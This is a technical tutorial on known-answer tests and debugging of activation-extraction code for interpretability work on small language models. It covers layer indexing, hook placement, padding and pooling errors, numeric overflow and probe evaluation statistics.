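# Known-answer tests for activation-extraction code on small language models

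## What an extraction pipeline is and why it needs a test with a known answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), it computes vectors, or lists of numbers, at many points in the network. These vectors are called activations, and some of them encode properties of the text, such as its language or tone. Interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside such networks. To study activations, its researchers need an extraction pipeline, which is code that runs texts through the model, copies the right vectors and saves them.

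A known-answer test runs the pipeline on a concept that other researchers have already detected in many models. Common choices are the language of a text, its sentiment and the truth of a statement. If the pipeline works, the concept should be detectable in the saved vectors. If the concept can't be detected, something probably needs fixing before the real experiment starts. Much of this debugging happens on small models, meaning here those with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

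### Why the result alone is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small model represents sarcasm. They collect 200 sarcastic and 200 sincere sentences, extract one vector from the model for each, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier does no better than chance. The model may have no representation of sarcasm, or the code may have saved vectors from the wrong layer or from the padding at the end of each text, which would produce the same score.

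Faults like these rarely stop the program, because the saved array has the right shape and holds plausible numbers. For example, Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of the Hugging Face transformers library, the standard source of code for open models, changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Correct code can produce a null result as well. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who uses a classifier to test one model for gender bias, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifier scores 1.0 on sentences that all carry an explicit gender marker. It scores 0.70 on a realistic corpus, where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer markers. The model is the same each time, so a weak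 score may mean that the model is unbiased or that the sentences contain too few markers for the classifier to detect bias.

The type of classifier matters too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear classifier recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, so a linear classifier can fail on structure that is present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that when every classifier tried has failed, researchers have strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. That seems right only if the classifiers received the right vectors. Ten classifiers trained on the same wrong array will all fail for the same reason, so their failures count as one piece of evidence.

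Positive results need the same suspicion. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for the cause of errors that GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, makes when naming the recipient of an object in a sentence. One internal feature seemed to be the cause because it separated failures from successes by 2.93 standard deviations, but switching it off did not restore accuracy, and a different feature ranked first when the random seed changed. The effect of vocabulary did hold up, with accuracy moving by more than 80 percentage points when the word for the object changed.

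A result can even look perfect because it contains no information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a standard requirement for simplified models of physical systems, that the simplified variables predict their own future, by applying it to a model that maps every state to zero. The model passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, since zero predicts zero without error. Similarly, an extraction script that returns the same vector for every text would do very well on a check that repeated runs agree.

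### One sentence through the pipeline

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, is a convenient example. It has 24 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists its width as 896, meaning it represents each token by 896 numbers.

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer. It might split "The film was a delight." into six tokens, the five words and the full stop. The model then uses each integer to look up a row in its embedding matrix, which has 151,936 rows according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The resulting vectors, one per token, are layer 0. Each depends only on its token, so "film" has the same layer 0 vector in a rave review and in a chemistry textbook.

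Next come 24 transformer blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on every token separately. Neither step replaces the token's vector. Each adds to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after block ℓ, and h(0) is its embedding. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its width stays at 896, although the feed-forward step works with 4,864 numbers internally. In models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for the full stop can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, while the vector for "The" cannot carry any about "delight".

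To read the residual stream, the researcher attaches a hook to each block. A hook is a function that runs whenever its module runs and copies the module's input or output. Many libraries handle this for the researcher. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted activations from eight models with TransformerLens, a library that gives every point in the network a fixed name, and from four with Hugging Face's own code, which can return the residual stream at every layer as a list.

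The pipeline now has a vector for every token at every layer, but most analyses need one vector per text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. Jeong uses the vector for the last token that is not padding (filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length). Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, use the vector for the last token of the prompt, and Hai and Li average the vectors over the tokens. The table gives the size of the array at each step, for the example sentence and for a batch of 32 texts padded to 40 tokens.

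| Step | One text of 6 tokens | 32 texts of 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 6 | 32 × 40 |
| Embeddings (layer 0) | 6 × 896 | 32 × 40 × 896 |
| Output of one block | 6 × 896 | 32 × 40 × 896 |
| Layers 0 to 24, from the hooks | 25 × 6 × 896 | 25 × 32 × 40 × 896 |
| After pooling | 25 × 896 | 25 × 32 × 896 |
| Stored vectors at one chosen layer | 896 | 32 × 896 |

The 24 blocks give 25 layers to store, because the embeddings count as layer 0. Pooling cuts the batch from about 28.7 million numbers to about 717,000, which is why most pipelines pool before they save. After pooling, you can't tell from the saved file which tokens went into it.

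### From vectors to a score

Let h now be the stored vector of one text at one layer, and let every text belong to a positive or a negative class, for example French and English. The simplest way to look for the concept is to average the vectors in each class and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋  and  v = d / ‖d‖

The vector d is the difference of means. Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives the direction v, a vector of length one along which the concept can vary. To project a text onto this direction, we multiply v and the text's vector h entry by entry and add up the products. The result, v · h, is the text's score. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) subtracts within matched pairs of texts and then averages, which gives the same d.

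A linear probe learns its direction instead. It is a small classifier, usually logistic regression:

P(positive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model stays frozen. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that for more than two classes, a matrix replaces w and a softmax replaces σ.

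The usual measure of success is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

A toy example with two dimensions instead of 896 shows how to calculate these quantities. The positive texts have the vectors (5, 6), (5, 8) and (2, 1), and the negative texts have (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 3). The class means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so d = (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). The positive texts then score 7.8, 9.4 and 2.0, and the negative texts score 0, 0.6 and 3.6. The positive text scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs (the exception is 2.0 against 3.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

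This score overstates how well the method works, because the researcher used the same six texts to compute the direction and to test it. If the researcher sets aside (2, 1) and (2, 3) and computes the direction from the other four texts, it ranks those four perfectly but puts the two new texts in the wrong order. Testing on texts that were set aside is called held-out evaluation, and it is essential with real vectors. A linear probe can separate even the six toy points without error, using w = (3, −1) and b = −4. In 896 dimensions, it can do this for up to 897 texts with any labels, unless the vectors happen to be affinely dependent, so a perfect score on those training texts is not evidence that the probe will work on new ones.

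Related texts must also stay on the same side of the train-test split. Mishra and colleagues used 135 families of four near-identical physics problems. They trained probes on 134 families and tested on the remaining one, repeating this 135 times, so that no probe was tested on a close copy of a problem in its training data.

According to Hai and Li, if two classes are normally distributed with equal spread and their centres lie δ standard deviations apart, the best possible AUC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.76 for δ = 1, 0.92 for δ = 2 and 0.998 for δ = 4. For explicit demographic markers they measured separations of roughly 8 to 40, where the AUC is almost exactly 1. A fault that cut the separation from 8 to 4 would go unnoticed, because it would lower the AUC by only about 0.002. Known-answer tests that use very easy concepts therefore catch gross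 faults but miss milder ones.

The same theory explains the auditor's weaker scores. When only three sentences in ten carry a marker, 49% of all pairs consist of two unmarked sentences, which can only be ranked at random. Even if every other pair is ranked correctly, the AUC cannot pass 0.51 + 0.245, or about 0.76. The AUC also varies by chance. For a classifier that guesses at random, its standard deviation is √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of held-out texts in each class. This is 0.058 with 50 texts in each class, so a score of 0.55 could easily be chance, but it falls to 0.018 with 500 in each, where the same score would be worth investigating.

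### Controls in the laboratory and known answers in cryptography

Laboratory scientists have long handled this problem with controls. A technician who tests blood for a virus also runs a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the virus, and a negative control, which is known not to. If the positive control comes out negative, the test has failed, whatever the patients' samples show. A positive result on the negative control means there is contamination somewhere. Computational work uses both kinds of control too. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), on clinical AI, uses well-established medical relationships as positive controls to check whether its pipeline recovers them. Its negative controls are unrelated pairs of exposure and outcome, which it uses to estimate how often the pipeline reports an effect that isn't there.

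A known-answer test is a positive control for extraction code. Luo and colleagues show why a null result needs one. They built a strict audit for activation steering, a technique that adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and applied it to a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The direction failed, but the audit might have been too strict for any direction to pass, and they write that a negative audit is "uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable". They therefore ran an audit of the same design on an easy case, a direction that makes the model continue English text in French. That direction passed in Qwen3-14B and in a second model, although the passes did not hold when the statistical assumptions were loosened slightly.

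*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly tested a model trained to answer questions about the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before using it on a new problem. On tasks absent from its training, the model reached 92.5% on identifying languages and 84.1% on telling singular from plural, where guessing gives 50%.

Negative controls for probes usually break the link between texts and labels. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), a probe counts as successful only if it clearly beats probes fitted to shuffled labels. Negative and positive controls can't replace each other. A pipeline that never finds anything will pass every negative control, so *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports both how often a test accepts empty candidates and how often it accepts genuine ones. Even good results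 on both measures don't establish that an interpretation is correct. In the same paper, a test for the meaning of learned features rejected all 16 empty candidates, but when the experimenters removed the features it had accepted, the effect on the model matched the supposed meaning in only 45% of cases.

The term "known-answer test" comes from cryptography. The US standards agency NIST publishes inputs for encryption algorithms such as AES together with the correct outputs, so programmers can check their code's results. NIST's *CAVP Testing* also supplies intermediate values to help with debugging, and cautions that checking against the published values is informal and does not replace official validation. Official validation requires an accredited laboratory to test the implementation, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. Some products must also test themselves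 each time they start up. Mozilla's *VE 09*, a page on the American requirements for cryptographic modules, says that the test "shall fail" if the output does not equal the known answer.

Much of this carries over to activations. The researcher should write down the expected answer before the run, and a failure should block the real experiment. Scoring every layer helps locate a fault, as checking intermediate values does. Part of the pipeline also allows a nearly exact comparison. Jeong extracted the same vectors from the same layer of Llama 3.2 3B with both of his tools and found an average cosine similarity of 0.999998, where 1 means an identical direction. This rules out a disagreement between the tools, but not a shared mistake such as reading the wrong token.

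The main difference is the source of the expected answer. The definition of AES determines its correct output, so a wrong output always means a fault in the implementation. The expectation that a language model represents sentiment along a readable direction rests only on observations of many models, and it may not hold for the one being tested. There is also no exact value to match, so the researcher has to decide what AUC counts as a pass.

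Jeong ran one extraction procedure on twelve models and compared how they arrange 21 emotions. Five model families agreed closely, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 among their instruction-tuned versions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, one of the two smallest models in the set, correlated with all the others at only about 0.2. Its activations nearly all pointed the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and the calculation produced invalid numbers beyond roughly the twelfth layer. Jeong could not fully separate a real property of the model from an effect of the 16-bit number format. If he had tested only Gemma, the obvious conclusion would have been that the code had a bug.

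### Why researchers debug on small models

Most people nevertheless start with small models, which need less memory and run faster. At two bytes per parameter, the 0.49 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B take up about 1 gigabyte of memory, and the 7.6 billion of Qwen2.5-7B take up about 15. Jeong could run the four smaller families on local hardware but had to rent graphics processors for the two larger ones. The GPT-2 study used a small model so that the whole experiment would fit on a laptop, with a set of prompts short enough to inspect by hand. When a run takes seconds, a researcher can also repeat a test after every change to the code. The weights have to be open, because hooks need access to the inside of the model, and companies that sell a model as an online service do not normally give that access.

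Debugging this way assumes that the small model has the concept at all, an assumption that can fail, as it did with Gemma-3 1B. It also assumes that code which works on the small model will work on the large one. That is a reasonable assumption within one model family, but between families even the names of the parts change. Dumas points out that the layers of GPT-2 are under `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama are under `model.model.layers`. Jeong had to extrapolate in a similar way because only one of his two tools supported SmolLM2 and Mistral 7B. He compared the tools on a Llama model that both could load, then relied on that result for the other two models. It is safer to check the extraction code separately on each model before any experiment begins, as Mishra and colleagues did with their models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

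## Reading the wrong layer or module

A hook copies whatever its module receives or returns, and many modules in a transformer return vectors of the same width. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a block, its attention module and its normalisation layers all return 896 numbers per token. A script that hooks the wrong module will run without an error, and its output will look normal.

### Layer numbers that are off by one

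Code libraries number the 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0 to 23. Hugging Face's list of residual vectors, `hidden_states`, starts with the embeddings, so the output of block N is `hidden_states[N+1]`. When Jeong compared TransformerLens and Hugging Face on Llama 3.2 3B, he had to match block 11 in TransformerLens with `hidden_states[12]`. A researcher who uses index 12 in both tools gets vectors from neighbouring blocks.

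It is easy to read the wrong layer, even in careful work. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for the layer where the truth of a statement is easiest to read in each of 14 language models. For six of the models, the paper gives two layer numbers that differ by one, such as 16 and 15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, or 8 and 7 for Llama-3.2-1B. Counting from the embeddings in one place and from the first block in another would explain the difference.

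Reading a neighbouring layer by mistake usually has a mild effect, because each block only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers share most of their content. The error matters more in shallow models. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 blocks, Vicidomini's AUC for truth fell from 0.691 at the best layer to 0.551 three blocks later. The error matters most when studying what a single block adds. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward step at the best layer pushed true statements towards the true side of the truth direction, with an effect size of +0.63. One block later the effect size was −0.64, so an off-by-one error would reverse the conclusion.

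The easiest check uses two different sentences that end in the same token, such as a full stop. At layer 0 the vectors for the two full stops must be identical, and after the first block they should differ. If they already differ at "layer 0", the list of activations probably starts one block too late. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so there the two sentences must also have the same number of tokens. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop for a related reason. A truth classifier then receives the same layer 0 vector for every sentence, so it must score exactly 0.5 there.

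### The last entry is different

The rule about N+1 has an exception at the end of the list. After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more before it computes the logits, its scores for every possible next token. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, a GPT-2 user gets 13 entries for 12 blocks and asks whether the last one comes before or after this final normalisation. In the library's code for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2, it comes after, so the last entry is the only one after the embeddings that isn't the raw output of a block.

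The difference is more than a change of scale. Llama and Qwen use a method called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight:

n(x) = (x / rms(x)) ⊙ γ

Dividing the vector (6, 8) by its root mean square, about 7.07, and multiplying by the weights γ = (2, 0.5) gives about (1.70, 0.57). The second entry, originally the larger, is now the smaller. A direction computed from raw vectors will not fit vectors normalised this way, and a plot of some property by layer may show a jump at the last layer that comes only from the normalisation.

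To find out which kind of vector the list holds, one can use a hook to capture the last block's output and compare it with the last entry. If they differ, applying the model's final normalisation to the hooked output should make them agree. This test needs only one short text and settles the question for the installed version of the library.

### When the library changes what a layer returns

The output a hook receives also depends on the version of transformers. Before version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers returned a tuple whose first item was the array of vectors, so hook code took `output[0]`. According to Dumas, these layers have returned the array itself since 4.54, so `output[0]` now selects the first text in the batch.

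The consequences depend on the next line of code. The table shows what happens to a batch of 32 texts padded to 40 tokens, where x is `output[0]`.

| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 32 × 40 × 896, all texts | 40 × 896, the first text |
| `x[:, -1, :]` | 32 × 896, last token of each text | error |
| `x[..., -1, :]` | 32 × 896, last token of each text | 896, last token of the first text |
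| `x.mean(dim=1)` | 32 × 896, average of each text | 40 numbers, one per token of the first text |

The error in the second row is the best outcome, since it stops the program. The third row is the most dangerous. If the script writes its result into 32 rows of a prepared array, PyTorch and NumPy will copy the single vector into every row. The array has the right shape, but all 32 texts have the vector of the first one. If each batch mixes the classes, the probe scores near chance. If the script processes all the positive texts before the negative ones, almost every batch contains only one class, and copies of the same vector end up in both the training and the test set. The probe can then score close to 1.0 because it was trained on copies of the test vectors.

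Testing the code on a single text will not reveal this, because the third row then gives the correct vector in both versions. A better test uses three texts padded to seven tokens and checks that the captured array has shape 3 × 7 × 896. All three sizes differ, so no axis can be mistaken for another. The hook can also check whether it received a tuple and take the first item only if it did, as the accessors in Dumas's library do.

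The release notes would not have helped much. The new return type is not among the six breaking changes listed in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, a copy of the notes. The notes do mention that the developers moved the handling of `output_hidden_states` out of the models' own code, but describe this as a simplification.

### The right block but the wrong quantity

Some pipelines save what the attention or feed-forward step contributes, instead of the whole residual stream. Qwen and Llama add the attention module's output directly to the stream. Gemma-2 puts another normalisation layer after each module and adds that layer's output to the stream, so a hook on the module itself captures the vector too early.

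Vicidomini found this by comparing the sum of the captured contributions with the actual change in the stream. On Gemma-2 the typical relative error was 0.94, hardly better than the error of 1 that would come from assuming the block changes nothing. After he moved the hooks to the outputs of the extra normalisation layers, the error fell to 0.00000008.

Module names make this fault more likely. In Gemma-2, the layer called `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the output of attention. In Llama and Qwen, the layer with that name normalises the input to the feed-forward step. A script that hooks this name in all three will save the attention contribution from Gemma-2 but a rescaled copy of the entire residual stream from Llama and Qwen. Vicidomini's code therefore identifies Gemma-2 by checking that a block has normalisation layers both before and after the feed-forward step, instead of relying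 on the name.

The Granite models multiply the attention and feed-forward outputs by a constant before adding them to the residual stream. In Phi-2, attention and the feed-forward step read the same input in parallel, so a script can calculate a "state between attention and feed-forward" that the model never uses. The exact position within the feed-forward step also matters. Vicidomini replaced the values of the gate, which controls how much of each number passes through, with averages. Doing this before the gate's nonlinear function instead of after it reversed the sign of the result.

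A pipeline that saves only the output of whole blocks avoids most of these problems, but it can still get altered values if the library changes the model's weights on loading. For example, GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's entries. TransformerLens can therefore remove that average in advance from everything the model writes to the residual stream without changing the model's predictions. A vector of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0).

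Preprocessing the weights makes little difference to a probe trained and tested on the same kind of vectors. It causes trouble when combining vectors from two sources, such as applying a direction from TransformerLens to activations from Hugging Face. It also causes trouble with Gemma Scope, a public set of feature dictionaries for Gemma-2, which needs raw activations because its developers trained it on them. In one case, preprocessed activations gave a reconstruction error of 8.65 in such a dictionary, which seemed to confirm the fault. Loading the raw weights only reduced the error to 8.58, because the error measure was unsuitable for a set of nearly identical texts. It is simpler to look up the loading options, turn the preprocessing off and compare one vector with the Hugging Face value.

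### Hooks that interfere with each other

Two pieces of code may hook the same layer and interfere with each other. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes this in an experiment that had to both read and change activations. It reports that since version 4.40, setting `output_hidden_states=True` makes the transformers library install its own hooks on every layer. The library's hooks and the experiment's hooks triggered each other in a loop. Sometimes Python stopped the program for exceeding its recursion limit. At other times the run finished and returned NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) without warning.

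He solved this by turning off the library's collection while his own hook was active, hooking one layer at a time, and removing each hook in a block of code that runs even after an error. The last precaution is useful in any pipeline, because a hook left over from a crashed notebook cell stays on the model and may keep modifying or recording activations in every later run. Reloading the model and repeating the extraction will show whether an old hook was involved.

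Marín also reports a misalignment between saved and inserted states. His experiment used activation patching, in which a researcher saves the state of one run at some layer, inserts it into another run and measures the effect. One run ended in a correct answer and the other in an incorrect one. The score measured how much of the correct answer's logit the patch restored, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning full restoration. StableLM-2 1.6B scored about 1.0 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on a group of control questions. Marín concluded that his code had matched the saved states to the wrong positions and so inserted a nearly finished state at every layer, and he excluded the model.

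Scores well above 1 suggest a fault, but the uniformity may not. Marín describes the two runs as differing only in their last token. Inserting the first run's complete state into the second at any layer should then turn the second run into the first and give a score of exactly 1. The results he accepted, averages near 0 for LLaMA-2 13B and around 0.2 for Mistral 7B, would then need an explanation too.

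The same reasoning gives a check for code that inserts activations. If the code replaces one text's states at every position of a layer with those from another text with the same number of tokens, the final logits should match the other text's logits up to rounding error. They won't match if the code saves from one layer and inserts at another.

### Number formats that overflow or round too much

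Most researchers run models in a 16-bit format to save memory. One such format, float16, cannot represent any finite number above 65,504. A larger value becomes infinity, and when a normalisation layer divides infinity by infinity, the result is NaN. Once NaN is in a token's residual stream, it stays there because later blocks only add to the stream.

This probably explains the NaN values that Jeong got in the base version of Gemma-3 1B from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. He did not trace the cause, but he recommends repeating the extraction in another format. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gave usable vectors at layer 15, so a numerical check that passes on one version of a model may fail on another.

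NaN is easy to detect unless a script silently replaces it with zero, which turns a numerical failure into a believable null result. A pipeline should first count the non-finite values and record the largest absolute value at each layer. If that value approaches 65,504, the float16 maximum, switching to bfloat16 will usually help because it covers about the same range as the 32-bit format. Converting saved vectors to 32 bits before any calculation, as Marín did, is also wise because computing a vector's length in float16 can overflow even when every entry is in range. For example, the square of 256 is 65,536, which exceeds the float16 maximum.

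bfloat16 has a wider range than float16 but less precision. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so if a block adds 0.5 to an entry of 300, the entry stays at 300. In this range, the steps are 0.25 in float16 and about 0.00003 in float32. Such rounding rarely matters for reading a strong concept from the residual stream, and Vicidomini used bfloat16 for that purpose. It matters a great deal when a researcher measures what a single block adds, because subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors leaves mostly rounding error.

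Eight-bit formats, which people use to fit larger models into memory, may change the results more. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions from two instruction-tuned models in float16 and compared them with earlier 8-bit results, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The arrangement of the emotions in float16 correlated with the 8-bit arrangement at only 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 for Mistral 7B. The models wrote the texts themselves, so the format may have changed the texts as well as the vectors. Still, there is little reason to take the risk with a small model, because many researchers can run the whole test in float32. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes up about 5.2 gigabytes.

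### Checks that need no concept

Each check so far tests for a particular fault. Several more general checks rely on facts that hold for any working model, whatever it represents, and take seconds to run on a small model.

**Repeated runs and different prompts.** Running the same text twice should give the same vectors. If it doesn't, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) may still be on, or an old hook may be changing the activations. Different texts should give different vectors at the chosen position. This second check once exposed a fault in a port of OLMo-3-7B to an analysis library. The port had left one of the attention weights unfilled. The model ran, but the vector at the last position was bit-for-bit identical for every prompt, so any probe trained on those vectors would have produced a meaningless score. The same model worked in an implementation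 that wraps the original Hugging Face code.

Identical vectors can also come from reading the wrong token. In *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, a forum user reads the first position of every text and always gets the same result. A reply points out that the tokenizer puts a start marker there. Testing for NaN before comparing vectors from different prompts is also worthwhile, because NaN counts as unequal to everything, including itself, so two arrays full of NaN will pass as different.

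**Rebuilding each block's change.** The identity from the previous section can be turned into a test. For every block, add the captured attention and feed-forward contributions and compare the sum with the change in the residual stream:

error = ‖(attention + feed-forward) − (h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1))‖ / ‖h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)‖

In float32, Vicidomini found a median error of about 0.0000001 across sentences and layers. He uses the median because the error becomes huge wherever a block adds almost nothing. His code stops if the check fails, which can happen in 16-bit formats even when every hook is correct, because of the rounding problem described above.

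He sets aside one such layer, block 27 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, because its change was close to zero. The error there may have another cause. Counting from zero, block 27 is the last of the model's 28 blocks, and a last state that already includes the final normalisation would also inflate the error in that block alone. This is the first possibility to rule out when only the last block fails.

The test detects a hook on the wrong module, a missing scale factor, and a mismatch in layer numbering between the states and the contributions. It can't detect a numbering error that shifts both equally, because the sums will still be correct.

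**Recomputing the logits.** A test can fix the layer numbering at the top of the network by applying the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to the raw output of the last block. The result should match the logits that the model returns, up to rounding. For Gemma-2, the calculation also has to include the final step that limits the size of the logits.

A Hugging Face forum user tried something similar and could not reproduce the model's output. The posted script normalises every state in the list, including the last, which is already normalised. In the toy example above, a second normalisation would turn (1.70, 0.57) into about (2.68, 0.22). The script also seems to take its prediction from the first position in the array, which is the start of the prompt at the first step of generation. Calling the model's own modules is safer than rewriting the formula by hand.

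A correct result here confirms only the last layer. But if the list starts with the true embeddings, each state plus the next block's change equals the next state, and the last state gives the right logits, then a wrong layer in between is very unlikely.

Jeong compared TransformerLens and Hugging Face as backends, the software that runs the model and exposes its activations. Across the 21 emotions, the cosine similarity between the two backends' vectors averaged 0.999998, and the lowest was 0.999997. For vectors of equal length, that average corresponds to a difference of about 0.2% of their length, which is plausible for rounding error in a 16-bit format.

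Cosine similarity ignores length, so a backend that doubled every vector would get a perfect score. It is also a weak test for a model like Gemma-3 1B base, whose activations nearly all point the same way. Also reporting the relative difference between the vectors solves the first problem and helps with the second. Jeong tested one layer of one Llama model, which uses RMSNorm, so his comparison could not have revealed the averages that TransformerLens can remove from GPT-2.

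Agreement between two backends is stronger evidence when they share less code. Two tools that both wrap Hugging Face's model implementation will agree even if that implementation has a bug. TransformerLens rewrites each architecture, so it provides a more independent check but may introduce errors of its own. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents an extraction tool that runs by default on vLLM, another separate implementation. Its developers compared its results for more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability tools, and found several incorrect outputs in the other tools. The comparison scripts are public, so researchers can run them on their own models.

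**Tests at loading time.** The nnterp library by Dumas performs some checks automatically. It gives the parts of different models the same names, so that the same line of code reads layer 5 of GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. Whenever it loads a model, it tests four things:

- whether the modules return arrays of the expected shape
- whether attention weights add up to 1
- whether changing an activation changes the output
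- whether the model still respects the order of the tokens when the code skips layers

These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. The attention-weights test applies only if the user has enabled access to those weights, and the nnterp documentation lists options for turning checks off. The documentation also suggests that an untested architecture is probably working correctly if it loads. That is reasonable for names and shapes, but a model can pass all four tests and still overflow on a longer text, and changing an activation will affect the output even at the wrong layer. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain.

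Mishra and colleagues required each model to pass instrument checks before the experiments. The two models they ran in TransformerLens passed tests of extraction, patching and determinism. Changing an activation moved a logit by 30.55 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 25.72 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the hooks were connected to the computation. For the third model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they read through custom hooks, they recorded only tests of determinism and answer probabilities. A model can pass both tests even if the hook saves vectors from the wrong layer. The evidence that extraction worked was therefore weakest for the model with custom hooks, where a mistake was most likely.

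A pipeline could pass every check here and still save the wrong vector for each text, because the checks don't test whether it reads the right token. If it reads a padding token after the text, the sums in each block are just as exact as they are for a word, and the vector still differs from one text to the next.

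## Reading the wrong tokens

Suppose a batch holds the six-token sentence "The film was a delight." and a review of 20 tokens. The sentence gets 14 padding tokens, which many tokenizers put after the text. A script that reads the last position (index −1) then gets the final token of the review but a padding token for the sentence. In a batch of 32 texts, all of different lengths, it reads the wrong token for 31 of them.

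Padding tokens on the right can attend to the text before them, so their vectors pick up some of its content. An easy concept may still be readable from those vectors, so a good score doesn't rule out that the code is reading padding.

### Finding the last real token

Padding on the left makes index −1 correct for every text but creates two other problems. First, the real tokens attend to the padding unless the script passes an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Second, the positions shift. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so a six-token sentence behind 14 padding tokens gets the vectors for positions 14 to 19 instead of 0 to 5. TransformerLens uses the mask to correct this, according to its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the library's source code. A script that calls Hugging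 Face's GPT-2 directly has to supply the position numbers itself. Llama and Qwen encode only the distance between tokens, so the shift makes no difference to them beyond rounding error.

With padding on the right, real tokens can't attend to the padding, so their vectors are correct even without a mask. The script only has to find the last real token. A common formula counts the ones in the mask and subtracts 1, which gives index 5 for the six-token sentence. But if the padding is on the left, index 5 is a padding token. The largest index where the mask is 1 is correct for padding on either side.

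Some scripts instead search for the first padding token and step back by one. This can fail when the same token marks both padding and the start of the text. TransformerLens uses the end-of-text token for either role if the tokenizer doesn't define a token for it. The search may then find the start token at index 0. Stepping back gives −1, which Python treats as the last position, so the script reads padding again.

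### Averages that include padding

To average over real tokens only, the script multiplies each token's vector h by its mask value m, adds up the results and divides by the number of real tokens:

average = Σ mₜhₜ / Σ mₜ

For example, a single entry of the vectors might have the values 2, 3, 1, 4, 3 and 5 for the six tokens of the sentence, which add up to 18, and 0.5 for each of the 14 padding tokens. Its values for the 20 tokens of the review would add up to 30.

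| Calculation | 6-token text | 20-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Average with the mask | 18 / 6 = 3.00 | 30 / 20 = 1.50 |
| Average without the mask | (18 + 7) / 20 = 1.25 | 30 / 20 = 1.50 |
| Padding set to zero, sum divided by 20 | 18 / 20 = 0.90 | 30 / 20 = 1.50 |

The sentence scores higher than the review with the mask and lower without it. The last row shows a partial correction, in which the script applies the mask but then calls an ordinary averaging function that still divides by 20.

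The wrong value also depends on the other texts in the batch. If the longest text had 40 tokens, the sentence's unmasked average would fall from 1.25 to 0.875. Shuffling the dataset would therefore change the stored vectors, even though the texts and the model stayed the same.

### The first token can swamp an average

A correct mask still leaves the first token in the average, and in many models this token's vector is extremely long. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the length (norm) of the start token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the six models they measured, usually within the first few layers. In Pythia 410M, which is smaller than any model of interest here, the jump came at layer 5 whatever the input. Researchers call such values massive activations. The same token is usually an attention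 sink, meaning that later tokens attend heavily to it.

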